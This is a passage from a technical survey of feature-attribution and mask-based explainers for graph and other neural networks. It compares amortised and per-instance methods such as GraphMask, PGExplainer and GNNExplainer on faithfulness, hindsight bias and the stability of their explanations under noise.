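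Erasure search and GNNExplainer kept almost no irrelevant edges but missed about five in six of the relevant ones. This is expected under hindsight bias, since one edge of the more common colour is enough to preserve a "yes" answer. Amortising GraphMask with the same objective raised its F1 from 41.2 to 99.4. However, the task favours a shared gate network. All edges of one colour in a graph carry the same message, so the correct mask is a simple rule about colours, which such a network can easily learn.

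De Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on the digit task. Their model first processes each digit together with the question, then counts. They compared each method's scores for the intermediate states with the correct scores, which weight every digit named in the question equally. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69, averaged 0.00 for DiffMask and 0.27 for erasure search. On the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, DiffMask scored 0.01 and the next best method 0.88.

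Integrated gradients did much worse here than on the coloured graphs, with divergences of 0.27 and 1.32. The two tests used different criteria. For the graphs, Schlichtkrull and colleagues turned its scores into keep-or-drop decisions, using the threshold that worked best on separate validation data, while De Cao and colleagues required equal scores for all the relevant digits.

The evidence from real models is less direct. De Cao and colleagues explained a language model's answer to a question about where the Broncos had practised before the Super Bowl. Erasure search kept little more than the answer and dropped the question. DiffMask without amortisation gave a similar result. The amortised version kept the question, the word "practice" and the places that could have been the answer. In principle, a baseline optimised for a single input could produce the prediction by itself and let the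 search mask the whole input, which would be a plainer form of overfitting.

De Cao and colleagues also turned amortisation off to test how well gradual optimisation could imitate erasure search on film-review sentences of up to 25 words. DiffMask's optimiser found a smallest possible mask for 33% of the sentences, while one based on reinforcement learning did so for 9%. Both produced masks that were similar in size to those from the exact search and overlapped heavily with them (F1 of 81 and 74). Two optimisers with the same objective can therefore produce different masks of similar size for the same sentence. Some of these differences probably arise because the optimisers miss the best mask, rather than because several masks tie exactly.

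GraphMask's largest real test used a three-layer graph network that answers questions by combining information from several documents. Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed all edges from one layer at a time and measured the model's accuracy, which was 59.0% with all edges present. The table shows the results alongside the share of each explanation that fell on each layer.

| Layer | Accuracy without its edges | GraphMask, amortised | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients |
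|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 33.1% | 51.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| Middle | 41.6% | 28.8% | 11.9% | 33.0% |
| Top | 52.0% | 19.6% | 83.8% | 55.7% |

Only amortised GraphMask gave the most weight to the layer whose removal did the most damage. In the non-amortised version, 0.4% of the kept edges were in the bottom layer and 91.0% in the top one. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues inspected GNNExplainer's masks, they mostly found top-layer edges leading directly to the predicted answer. Those edges are enough to reproduce the answer after the lower layers have processed the input.

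However, removing a whole layer is a crude test. Removing every edge that GraphMask had kept, in all three layers, lowered accuracy only to 45.2%, whereas removing just the bottom layer's edges lowered it to 33.1%. Some of the damage in the layer test must therefore come from disturbing the network rather than from losing the information that the edges carried.

None of these experiments added noise to an input and explained it again. They measure faithfulness, and an unfaithful mask can be very stable. For example, when the 1s outnumber the 8s, erasure search returns an empty mask, and adding noise won't change that as long as the answer stays "no".

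The two teams did measure how much the explanations vary with the random seed used in training. Across five seeds, the standard deviation of DiffMask's scores for input tokens was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GraphMask, Schlichtkrull and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 on the question-answering model, and 0.74 and 0.79 on two models that identify who did what to whom in a sentence. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between seeds, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Changing the seed therefore changes some of GraphMask's decisions about which edges matter.

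### Does the improvement come from amortisation?

Schlichtkrull and colleagues use "amortisation" to cover two changes. One network computes the gates for all inputs, and it receives only information that was available to the model at the layer in question. A gate network with access to later layers could use the final answer to choose its gates, dropping the 1s if the answer is yes and everything if it is no. It would then have hindsight bias even though it served all inputs. Per-instance optimisation always has access to the final answer, because its loss compares the masked output with the final prediction.

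An earlier explainer for images separates the two changes to some extent. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, insert an information bottleneck into a trained classifier. At one layer, they replace each activation $r$ with

$$z=w\,r+(1-w)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with the same mean and variance as the activation normally has, and $w$ lies between 0 and 1. They look for weights $w$ that let through as little information as possible while the classifier still recognises the image. Regions that must let information through receive high scores, measured in bits.

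Schulz and colleagues find the weights in two ways. The Per-Sample Bottleneck optimises them for one image, using ten steps on ten copies of it with different noise. The Readout Bottleneck is amortised because it trains a network on a large image collection to predict them. But that network takes as input the classifier's activations from several depths after a complete run, including layers above the bottleneck.

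The per-instance version did better in two tests. In the first, Schulz and colleagues measured the share of the highest-scoring pixels that lay inside a box drawn around the object. For the VGG-16 classifier, this share was 0.593 with the per-instance version and 0.437 with the amortised one. The second test replaced image tiles in order of their scores, once from the highest and once from the lowest. An explanation scored higher when the two orders differed more in their effect on the classifier. The per-instance version scored 0.582 and the amortised one 0.490.

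The box test is a weak measure of faithfulness because a classifier may also use the background. The tile test is more relevant to hindsight bias. If an image shows two dogs and the explanation marks only one, removing the marked dog leaves enough evidence for the class, which lowers the explanation's score. The result is therefore evidence against a general rule that amortised masks are more faithful. It is consistent with the idea that access to later layers causes the harm, but the readout network was also very small and may have predicted the weights poorly.

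The Per-Sample Bottleneck still showed signs of overfitting. Some layers of the classifier skip parts of their input, and without smoothing, the optimised mask reproduced the resulting grid pattern. Schulz and colleagues removed the pattern by blurring the mask during optimisation. They note that the method may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class, as with the two 8s. They still recommend the per-instance version.

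The information bottleneck in the coloured-graph test is an adaptation of the amortised readout. Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed its access to later layers, so that access can't explain its low F1 of 52.6. It did poorly even with a shared network and restricted information. Possible reasons are its soft gates, its use of random noise instead of a learned baseline, and its different penalty. The experiments don't test GraphMask with a shared gate network that can see later layers, so they can't show how much of the rise from 41.2 to 99.4 comes from sharing the network and how much from restricting what it sees.

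Learned feature selectors give another reason not to credit amortisation alone. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani and colleagues, 2021) studies explainers that train a selector together with a second network, which predicts the label from the selected features. It proves that the selector can encode the label in its choice of a single feature. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) recounts one of the 2021 paper's experiments, in which learned explainers for handwritten digits selected one black background pixel whose position was enough to predict the digit with more than 90% accuracy. GraphMask and DiffMask leave less room for such codes because they test the masked input on the original model, which does not adapt to the selector.

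Puli and colleagues call an explanation "encoding" if the choice of features reveals more about the label than the features' values do. Erasure search on the digit task fits this definition. An 8 in a sequence doesn't determine the answer, but if the search kept that 8, the answer must be yes. Encoding differs slightly from hindsight bias, however. A mask that keeps every 8 and every 1 is also encoding, because a reader can infer that the dropped positions contain neither digit.

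Integrated gradients narrows the problem further. It explains each coloured graph separately and trains no explainer, yet it reached an F1 of 90.8. It gradually increases the messages from zero to full strength and averages the gradients along the way. It never has to select one of two equivalent edges, and nothing in the method favours omitting one.

Shapley values have the same property. For the sequence 8, 3, 8, 1, let the model's output be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two 8s then share the credit equally, with a Shapley value of 2/3 each, while the 1 has −1/3 and the 3 has 0. A small change in the model's outputs shifts these values only slightly. Hindsight bias and ties come from searching for the smallest mask that preserves one prediction, so the argument applies to erasure search, GNNExplainer and similar methods. It gives no reason to think that an exact Shapley value computed for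 one input is overfitted.

Integrated gradients also has problems in deeper networks. On the question-answering model, it gave only 11.3% of its total score to the bottom layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues explain that information from distant nodes must pass through several partly closed edges during the averaging, so the method underestimates long paths.

### When the smallest mask is the right answer

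Some users want to know what was enough to produce a prediction, and for them a single 8 is a correct explanation. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) deliberately look for such explanations by removing features from one input step by step. Their method returns minimal subsets of features that lead to the same decision even if all other values are missing. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), an explanation of a crash is a minimal set of obstacles that still causes it once the others are removed. Engineers testing an autonomous system can keep those obstacles, vary the rest of the scene and generate more crashes to study.

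*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that optimises a separate mask for each image to find pixels sufficient for the prediction. It tests each mask with several replacements for the hidden pixels, so that the result doesn't depend on one favourable background. Even a version with only 50 optimisation steps, taking 4.9 seconds per image, beat every baseline on benchmarks that remove or retain pixels in order of importance. But a benchmark that only checks whether the retained pixels preserve the prediction can't detect hindsight bias, because a lone 8 would pass it.

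Users who want sufficient sets also face the choice between a single search and a shared network. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains a classifier to output a small sufficient set along with each prediction. Users can choose whether the set should be sufficient when a fixed baseline replaces the other features, when random values do, or when an attacker chooses their values within a limited range. Because the model learns to predict from these sets, the method changes the classifier and can't explain one already in use.

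A method that returns only one minimal set hides any others, however it finds that one. Shitole and colleagues display several sets for an image and show the effect of removing each patch. In a study with 100 participants, people who saw these displays were significantly better than people who saw ordinary heatmaps at judging which of two partly covered images the classifier would recognise more confidently. Listing the alternatives would also help with noise in the digit example, because both 8s would be on the list before and after the pixels changed, and only their order would differ.

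## Do jointly learned graph explainers change less when the graph is perturbed?

The most direct evidence on amortisation and input noise comes from experiments that perturb a graph, explain it again and compare the two explanations. In two studies, explanations from amortised explainers usually changed less than those from a per-instance explainer with nearly the same objective. In a third, neither kind of explainer was more stable than a random choice of edges, and in a fourth, which kind was more stable depended on the measure of similarity.

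### Two explainers with nearly the same objective

GNNExplainer, which Rex Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, explains one graph at a time. It looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ of the input graph that carries as much information as possible about the model's prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S\subseteq G}\ I(Y;G_S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G_S).$$

$I$ is the mutual information and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(Y)$ doesn't depend on the choice of subgraph, so the method is looking for a subgraph that leaves the model as certain as possible. Certainty alone is not enough, since the model could be certain of a different class. In practice the loss therefore uses the probability of the class $c$ that the model predicted for the full graph:

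$$\min_{M}\ -\log P_f\big(Y=c\mid G_M\big)+\beta\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}+\mu\,R(M).$$

$M_{ij}$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $G_M$ is the graph with its edges weighted by $M$. The second term penalises large explanations, and $R$ pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

Suppose a model classes a molecule as toxic and each kept bond adds 0.05 to the loss. Keeping six bonds that preserve a probability of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.41. Keeping two bonds that preserve a probability of 0.80 gives a loss of 0.32, so the explainer selects those two. A different pair that preserves 0.79 has a loss of 0.34, which is close enough that noise can reverse the order of the two pairs.

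GNNExplainer treats every $M_{ij}$ as a free parameter and optimises all of them for the graph at hand. PGExplainer, which Dongsheng Luo and colleagues introduced in 2020, minimises a similar loss over a whole training set and computes the weights with a shared network:

$$M_{ij}=g_\theta(h_i,h_j).$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the embeddings of the two nodes, meaning the lists of numbers that the graph network has computed for them.

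Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, contains about 133,000 bonds. GNNExplainer would fit a separate number for each bond, using only the molecule that contains it. PGExplainer scores every bond with the same function, so it can't give different scores to two bonds whose atoms have the same embeddings.

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer share an objective, which makes them the cleanest available pair for studying amortisation, but they differ in more than amortisation. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) notes that GNNExplainer can also mask node features, which PGExplainer can't, and that PGExplainer has an additional constraint that favours connected explanations.

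PGExplainer's shared network gives a structural reason to expect stability. If noise adds an edge beyond the three-step reach of a three-layer graph network, $h_i$ and $h_j$ stay the same, and so does PGExplainer's score for the edge between them. GNNExplainer has to optimise all the weights again, and because they share one loss, a change anywhere can affect the rest. However, Mutagenicity molecules average only about 30 atoms, so three steps can cover much of a molecule. A new edge can also displace another from the top of the ranking even if the existing scores stay the same.

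### RCExplainer and shared decision regions

Bajaj, Chu and colleagues argue in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) that GNNExplainer easily overfits noise because it optimises each explanation independently. Their alternative, RCExplainer, also trains a shared network that turns pairs of node embeddings into edge weights, but its loss is based on the boundaries between the explained model's classes.

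A graph classifier combines its node embeddings into a single vector $\phi(G)$, and its final layers turn this vector into a class. If those layers are piecewise linear, as with ReLU activations, flat boundaries of the form $w^\top x+b=0$ divide the space of vectors into regions. All graphs in the same region receive the same class.

A network can have too many boundaries to list, so Bajaj and colleagues sample 50 per class. For each sampled graph, they take the gap between the two highest outputs of the final layers and use its gradient to find a nearby boundary. A greedy procedure then builds a region for one class. At each step, it adds the boundary with the highest ratio of graphs excluded from other classes to graphs lost from the right class. The procedure repeats on the uncovered graphs until every graph belongs to a region.

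For a boundary $i$ of the region that contains $G$, let $B_i(G)=w_i^\top\phi(G)+b_i$. The sign of $B_i$ shows which side of the boundary the graph is on. If $G_M$ is the graph weighted by the explanation and $G_{1-M}$ is the remainder, the two main terms of the loss are

$$L_{\text{same}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(-B_i(G)\,B_i(G_M)\big),\qquad L_{\text{opp}}=\min_i\ \sigma\big(B_i(G)\,B_i(G_{1-M})\big),$$

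where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the explanation alone stays in the original region. The second is small when removing the explanation pushes the graph across at least one boundary.

For example, suppose there is one boundary, with $B(G)=2$ and $B(G_M)=1.5$. Then $L_{\text{same}}=\sigma(-3)\approx0.05$. If the remainder has $B=-1$, it lies on the other side of the boundary and $L_{\text{opp}}=\sigma(-2)\approx0.12$. If it has $B=1$, it stays on the original side and $L_{\text{opp}}$ rises to 0.88.

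Bajaj and colleagues reason that a boundary shared by many graphs is unlikely to reflect the noise in any one of them. Like the other training losses, this one does not directly reward stability. To find out how much the boundaries contribute, they also trained RCExp-NoLDB, which has the same design but works directly with class probabilities.

### The noise test of 2021

To test the explainers, Bajaj and colleagues added random noise to a graph's node features and randomly added or deleted edges. They kept only noisy copies whose predicted class matched the original's. They treated the eight highest-scoring edges of the original explanation as the correct answer and measured how well the noisy copy's scores recovered them.

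Their measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random edge from the original top eight scores higher than a random edge from outside it. A value of 1 means every top-eight edge still ranks above all the others, and random scores give 0.5. The tests used Mutagenicity, another set of molecules called NCI1, and BA-2motifs, a synthetic dataset in which each graph's class depends on whether it contains a house shape or a cycle.

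Averaged over ten runs, GNNExplainer had the lowest AUC on most datasets across noise levels. PGExplainer was generally more robust, and RCExplainer did best on all three datasets, although PGExplainer came close on Mutagenicity. RCExplainer also clearly beat RCExp-NoLDB on BA-2motifs and NCI1, so a shared network alone doesn't explain its result. The trends were similar with the top four or top twelve edges.

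GNNExplainer's AUC was well below 1 even with no noise, because separate runs on the same graph gave different explanations. Its results on noisy graphs reflect both this variation and the input noise, so the ranking in the test doesn't establish which method is more sensitive to input noise alone. In a hypothetical case, if changing 10% of the edges lowered GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.80 to 0.75 and PGExplainer's from 1 to 0.85, PGExplainer would still have the higher AUC, but input noise would have affected it more.

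Bajaj and colleagues suggest that PGExplainer did well on Mutagenicity because its molecules share many structures, such as carbon rings, which a shared network can learn to recognise. They say that graphs in the other two datasets share very few structures. This explanation fits BA-2motifs poorly, because every graph there contains one of only two shapes, so PGExplainer's weaker result on that dataset remains largely unexplained.

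They also measured accuracy without noise on four synthetic tasks where a planted shape determines a node's class. The AUC here measures how well the scores pick out the shape's edges.

| Task | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.998 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.945 | 0.995 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.995 |

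The methods that were more stable in the noise test were also more accurate here. But the same shape recurs throughout each task, which favours a shared network. The planted shape also only approximates what the model used, since a model can predict the right class in other ways.

### GNNX-Bench

Kosan and colleagues tested more explainers on more datasets. They added edges between random pairs of unconnected nodes and used the Jaccard index to compare the edges each explainer selected before and after the change. The amortised explainers were consistently more stable than GNNExplainer and CF², another per-instance method. PGExplainer and RCExplainer were the most stable. All the methods became less stable as more edges were added. They were also less stable on IMDB-B, whose graphs connect actors who appeared in the same film. These graphs have about 97 edges on average, which leaves more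 edges to choose from.

Kosan and colleagues switched off RCExplainer's counterfactual term in this test, so it cannot explain the method's stability. They also changed the features of 10% to 50% of the nodes in two datasets, and GNNExplainer was again the least stable.

They attribute the weakness of per-instance methods to a failure to generalise to unseen data. But GNNExplainer does not need to generalise, because it optimises a new mask for the noisy graph. A more likely cause is that each optimisation can end at a different mask of similar quality.

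TAGExplainer is also amortised, but it was less stable than PGExplainer and RCExplainer. It trains a shared explainer without using the graph network's task. Kosan and colleagues suspect that relying on gradients alone makes it prone to overfitting. TAGExplainer's result shows that a shared network doesn't guarantee high stability, and that how the network learns also matters.

The benchmark also measures how much explanations differ when only the explainer's random seed changes. The table gives the average Jaccard index over three pairs of seeds, with ten edges per explanation. The last column gives the estimated overlap between two random sets of ten edges in a graph of average size.

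| Dataset | GNNExplainer | CF² | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | RCExplainer | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Mutag | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| IMDB-B | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| AIDS | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

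GNNExplainer had the lowest overlap on five of the six datasets, but on Mutag it beat PGExplainer and TAGExplainer. CF² matched or beat PGExplainer on several datasets, so a per-instance method isn't necessarily unstable. The high figures for AIDS are partly due to its small graphs. The molecules have about 16 bonds on average, and in a molecule of that size any two sets of ten bonds must share at least four.

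These differences come from sampling noise in GNNExplainer and CF², but from training randomness in the amortised methods. Users of the amortised methods therefore see them only if they retrain the explainer.

How stable explanations look also depends on how they are compared. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compare repeated explanations of the same input by scaling each set of edge scores to length 1, then taking 1 minus half the distance between them. Two independent sets of random scores, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, would get about 0.65 on this scale. Nerini and colleagues find that several widely used explainers are highly stable by this measure but often do little better than random orderings at identifying the features or edges that affect the model's output.

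A similar problem arises with the counterfactual explanations in GNNX-Bench, which change a graph until the model's prediction changes. Under feature noise on Mutagenicity, RCExplainer's Jaccard index was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 for CF². But the index measures overlap between the whole graphs that remain after the change, and RCExplainer usually removes just one edge. If it removes one bond from a 31-bond molecule, and a different bond once noise is added, the two remaining graphs still share 29 of 31 bonds, an index of 0.94. A high index therefore doesn't show that the explainer chose the same bond both times.

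Kosan and colleagues measure the quality of explanations by sufficiency, the share of graphs for which the explanation alone leads to the original prediction. GNNExplainer, the least stable method, was among the best on this measure, while PGExplainer did worse than the other amortised methods on test graphs. GNNExplainer's sufficiency also varied little between seeds, even though its explanations changed. Kosan and colleagues conclude that one graph can have several explanations of similar quality. This fits the earlier argument about ties, and it means high sufficiency can't rule out hindsight bias.

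### A test in which both methods performed at chance level

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, approach stability through mathematics as well as experiments. For GraphMask, they prove that the change in the gate for an edge has an upper limit:

$$\big\|z_{u',v}-z_{u,v}\big\|_2\le\gamma\,\big\|q_{u',v}-q_{u,v}\big\|_2 .$$

Here $u'$ is a slightly altered version of node $u$, $z$ is the gate for the edge to a neighbour $v$, and $q$ contains the embeddings of the two nodes. The constant $\gamma$ is larger when the weights of the gate network are larger.

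The same reasoning applies to any shared network that computes edge scores smoothly from embeddings, including PGExplainer's. But the limit is useful only if $\gamma$ is small and the explained model's embeddings don't change much. It also applies only to the scores, so edges with nearly equal scores can still swap ranks, which can change which ones are selected as the top edges.

Agarwal and colleagues made small changes to a node's features and rewired its edges with a small probability. They kept the top 25% of the edges as the explanation. Instability is the average difference between the masks before and after the change. Unfaithfulness is the average difference between the model's outputs with and without the mask, measured on the node and its altered copies. The table gives the results for edge-based methods on a graph of credit customers and a citation network. Lower values are better.

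| Method | Instability, credit | Unfaithfulness, credit | Instability, citations | Unfaithfulness, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.020 | 0.378 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.376 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.364 | 0.028 | 0.381 | 0.338 |
| GraphMask | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.125 | 0.586 |

If two explanations each select a quarter of the edges independently at random, a given edge appears in exactly one of them with probability $2\times0.25\times0.75=0.375$. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were both close to this chance level, and amortisation made almost no difference.

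This is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. Agarwal and colleagues classified single nodes in large networks, whereas Bajaj and colleagues and Kosan and colleagues classified whole graphs in their noise tests. PGExplainer may have given many edges almost the same score, so that tiny changes decided which ones reached the top quarter. The evaluation could also have added randomness, since a trained PGExplainer is normally a fixed function.

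Of the nine methods tested, including two random baselines, GraphMask was the most stable on both the credit data and the citation network. It was also the most faithful on the credit data, but the least faithful on the citation network. However, random edges had the best faithfulness scores on most of the study's nine datasets. If a node's neighbours carry similar information, almost any quarter of its edges may preserve the prediction, so a good score doesn't show that an explainer found the edges the model relied on.

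### A repeat in 2026

In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) ran GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on the same models and perturbed graphs. They generated 25 altered versions of each graph using random walks, kept the ten most similar to the original and explained each. Their stability score adds up how similar these explanations are to the original graph's explanation, giving more weight to higher-quality explanations.

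Two indices measure the similarity between explanations. The learned index uses a separate neural network to embed the nodes of both explanations, pairs up similar nodes and averages their similarity. The kernel index has no trained parameters and adds up the similarity of all pairs of nodes. Higher scores mean greater stability, but the two scales are not comparable.

| Dataset | Edges kept | GNNExplainer, learned index | PGExplainer, learned index | GNNExplainer, kernel index | PGExplainer, kernel index |
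|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 6 | 0.67 | 3.30 | 1,280 | 1,155 |
| Mutag | 12 | 2.57 | 4.81 | 5,647 | 4,706 |
| BA-2motifs | 6 | 1.11 | 1.38 | 523 | 378 |
| BA-2motifs | 12 | 1.83 | 2.28 | 2,478 | 1,957 |

In every row, PGExplainer was more stable on the learned index and GNNExplainer was more stable on the kernel index. The same was true for explanations of eight and ten edges.

The size of the explanations may account for part of this reversal. Because the kernel index is a sum, it tends to grow with the number of nodes. Twelve connected edges touch at most 13 nodes, while twelve scattered edges can touch 24. Verma and colleagues note that picking the highest-scoring edges doesn't guarantee a connected explanation. On Mutag, PGExplainer's explanations matched known chemical structures two to three times as well as GNNExplainer's, which suggests that GNNExplainer's edges were more scattered.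 If so, spreading its edges over more of the molecule raised GNNExplainer's score on the kernel index.

The quality weighting also favours PGExplainer on BA-2motifs, where its fidelity was more than twice GNNExplainer's but its score on the learned index was only about 25% higher. Fidelity here combines how much removing an explanation affects the prediction with how well the explanation alone preserves it. Without the weighting, GNNExplainer might well have scored higher. On Mutag, the two methods had almost the same fidelity, yet PGExplainer's score on the learned index was five times as high for six edges. This result is therefore the study's clearest evidence for PGExplainer.

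### Does GNNExplainer pick up the noise itself?

An explanation can change when noise is added without including any of that noise, for example by switching between two genuine pieces of evidence. *HiSE* (2026) tests more directly whether explainers select noise. It adds meaningless features to graphs with several types of nodes and counts how many each method marks as important. In many settings, GNNExplainer selected more of these features than a random choice did.

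This agrees with Bajaj and colleagues' claim that GNNExplainer overfits noise, but *HiSE* gives a different reason. Masking features can produce inputs unlike the model's training data, and in high dimensions this can exaggerate the incidental influence of noise. An amortised explainer that learns from masked inputs could have the same problem. The experiment therefore supports the claim that GNNExplainer overfits noise, but it doesn't show that using a shared network would prevent this.

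An edge's surroundings can also inflate its score. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) explains a graph, then explains the resulting explanation and compares each edge's two scores. Some edges score highly the first time only because of the messages passing around them, and score lower the second time. The proposed correction adjusts the scores using the size of this change, without further training. Adding a random edge also alters the messages around existing edges, so the scores of these edges may be among the first to change under noise, though this is a conjecture and not a finding of the study.

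### Perturbations chosen to mislead

An attacker can search for the edges whose change does the most damage, which random noise will rarely hit. Kosan and colleagues tried a method for attacking graph classifiers that flips edges, deleting those that exist and adding those that don't. The explanations changed more than under random additions, and GNNExplainer's again changed more than those of the amortised methods. Kosan and colleagues attribute the larger effect to flips being able to delete edges as well as add them. But they allowed a query size of only one, which left the attack little room to search, so the result is weak evidence of how amortised explainers would cope with a determined attacker.

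Small, targeted changes to a graph can alter PGExplainer's explanation. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) shows examples in which changing two edges makes the graph network misclassify a graph and also changes PGExplainer's explanation. Because the prediction changed too, this is weaker evidence against the explainer than an attack that altered only the explanation would be.

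The paper's defence, XGNNCert, divides a graph into parts and combines the results with two votes, one on the class and one on which edges belong in the explanation. For any change to the graph within a certain limit, the method guarantees that the predicted class stays correct and that the explanation stays close to the original.

A simplified example shows how voting can give such a guarantee. Suppose a scheme produces 30 subgraphs, and each edge that an attacker changes can affect only one of them. The lowest-ranked edge in the explanation has 18 votes, and the highest-ranked edge left out has 9. Changing four edges can take at most four votes from the first and give four to the second, which leaves the first ahead by 14 to 13. Changing five could put it behind by 13 to 14, so the guarantee for this pair covers every possible attack that changes up to four edges.

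The guarantee applies to the voting classifier and its explanation, so a user who wants to explain an existing model has to replace that model's predictions with the vote. The classifier trains on subgraphs as well as complete graphs.

The vote count in the example works only if the votes from subgraphs the attacker hasn't touched stay the same. GNNExplainer's sampling noise can change these votes, and the 2025 paper reports separate experiments in which GNNExplainer's explanations are unstable. A trained PGExplainer meets the condition because it returns the same scores for the same subgraph. GNNExplainer with a fixed random seed would also meet it, so this kind of guarantee requires a deterministic explainer but not necessarily an amortised one.

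## Does the advantage hold for tables and images, or does the explained model decide?

Outside graphs, the closest comparison comes from Khan and colleagues, who tested an amortised explainer, CXPlain, against two per-instance methods on tables and images. CXPlain was less stable than SHAP in most of their tests. Making the explained model smoother improved the stability of all three methods. However, they compared different data points instead of adding noise to one input, and few other studies have tested a separately trained explainer on noisy images or time series.

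### How CXPlain learns to explain

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, score each feature by how much the model's error rises without it. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, they compute

$$\Delta_i(x)=\ell\big(y,f(x_{-i})\big)-\ell\big(y,f(x)\big),\qquad \omega_i(x)=\frac{\Delta_i(x)}{\sum_j\Delta_j(x)}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss, and $x_{-i}$ is the input with feature $i$ replaced by zero or by its average over the dataset. The second step turns the increases into shares that add up to 1.

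In the earlier example, the review "not good" has the true label "negative". If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of that label, the full review has a loss of 0.11. Removing "not" raises the loss to 2.30, and removing "good" raises it to 0.51. These increases of 2.20 and 0.41 give shares of 0.84 and 0.16. The share of "good" is positive, although its Shapley value was slightly negative, because CXPlain only removes one word at a time from the complete review, where "good" makes the negative prediction more confident.

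Schwab and Karlen compute these shares for $N$ training inputs, then train a network $g_\theta$ to predict them by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i\omega_i(x_n)\ln\frac{\omega_i(x_n)}{g_\theta(x_n)_i}.$$

This is training by regression, with a different measure of distance. Each training input needs one model run for the full input and one for each feature, so 10,000 images divided into 49 patches need 500,000 runs. The network does not need the label of a new input. Schwab and Karlen point out that anyone who knows the label can skip the network and use the shares directly.

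The CXPlain paper tested the method's accuracy on two image classifiers by masking the pixels with the highest scores and measuring how much the classifier's confidence fell. On a classifier that tells 8s from 3s, CXPlain performed about as well as DeepSHAP, the best of the other methods. On one that tells gorillas from zebras, it did significantly better than LIME.

Schwab and Karlen also estimate how far a score can be trusted by training several explainers on random resamples of the training data. They take the median score for each feature and treat the spread as its uncertainty. On the digits, uncertainties from even five explainers correlated with the errors in the feature ranking, and larger ensembles did better.

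### What a smooth model guarantees

Khan and colleagues ask how stable explanations must be if the explained model is smooth. They call a model probabilistically Lipschitz if, for random inputs $x$ and $x'$ within a distance $r$ of each other,

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|_p\,\big]\ge 1-\alpha .$$

A small $L$ means that nearby inputs usually receive similar predictions. For Shapley values and for explanations that remove one feature at a time, Khan and colleagues derive a minimum level of astuteness at

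$$\lambda=2\,\sqrt[p]{d}\,L,$$

where $d$ is the number of features. In other words, with a probability close to $1-\alpha$, the explanations of two nearby inputs are at most $\lambda$ times as far apart as the inputs.

The proof for Shapley values starts from the change in one feature's score. Let $x_S$ be the input with all features outside $S$ set to zero. Then

$$\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')=\sum_{S}w_S\Big(\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x'_{S\cup\{i\}})\big]-\big[f(x_S)-f(x'_S)\big]\Big),$$

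where the weights $w_S$ add up to 1. Zeroing the same features in both inputs cannot move them further apart, so each square bracket is at most $L\|x-x'\|_p$ in size. By the triangle inequality, their difference is at most twice that. The weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so $2L\|x-x'\|_p$ also limits the change in the score. Combining $d$ such scores into one distance adds the factor $\sqrt[p]{d}$. For single-feature removal the argument is the same, except that $S$ is always the full set without feature $i$.

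The third method, RISE, scores a feature by the model's average output over random masks that keep it. Since RISE doesn't subtract one output from another, its limit has no factor of 2 and is $\sqrt[p]{d}\,L$. With Euclidean distance ($p=2$) and an image of 784 pixels, the limit is $56L$ for Shapley values and $28L$ for RISE.

The proof relies on the model being smooth on masked inputs, which may be unlike anything in the data. For Shapley values, Khan and colleagues allow for this by replacing $\alpha$ with a possibly larger $\beta$. For single-feature removal they keep $\alpha$, but their proof assumes that the model's outputs differ no more on masked inputs than on complete ones. This assumption would fail for a model that is smooth on real photographs but erratic on photographs with one patch blacked out. The result holds without the assumption if the model is Lipschitz on all inputs,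 including masked ones. For RISE, Khan and colleagues prove only this deterministic case.

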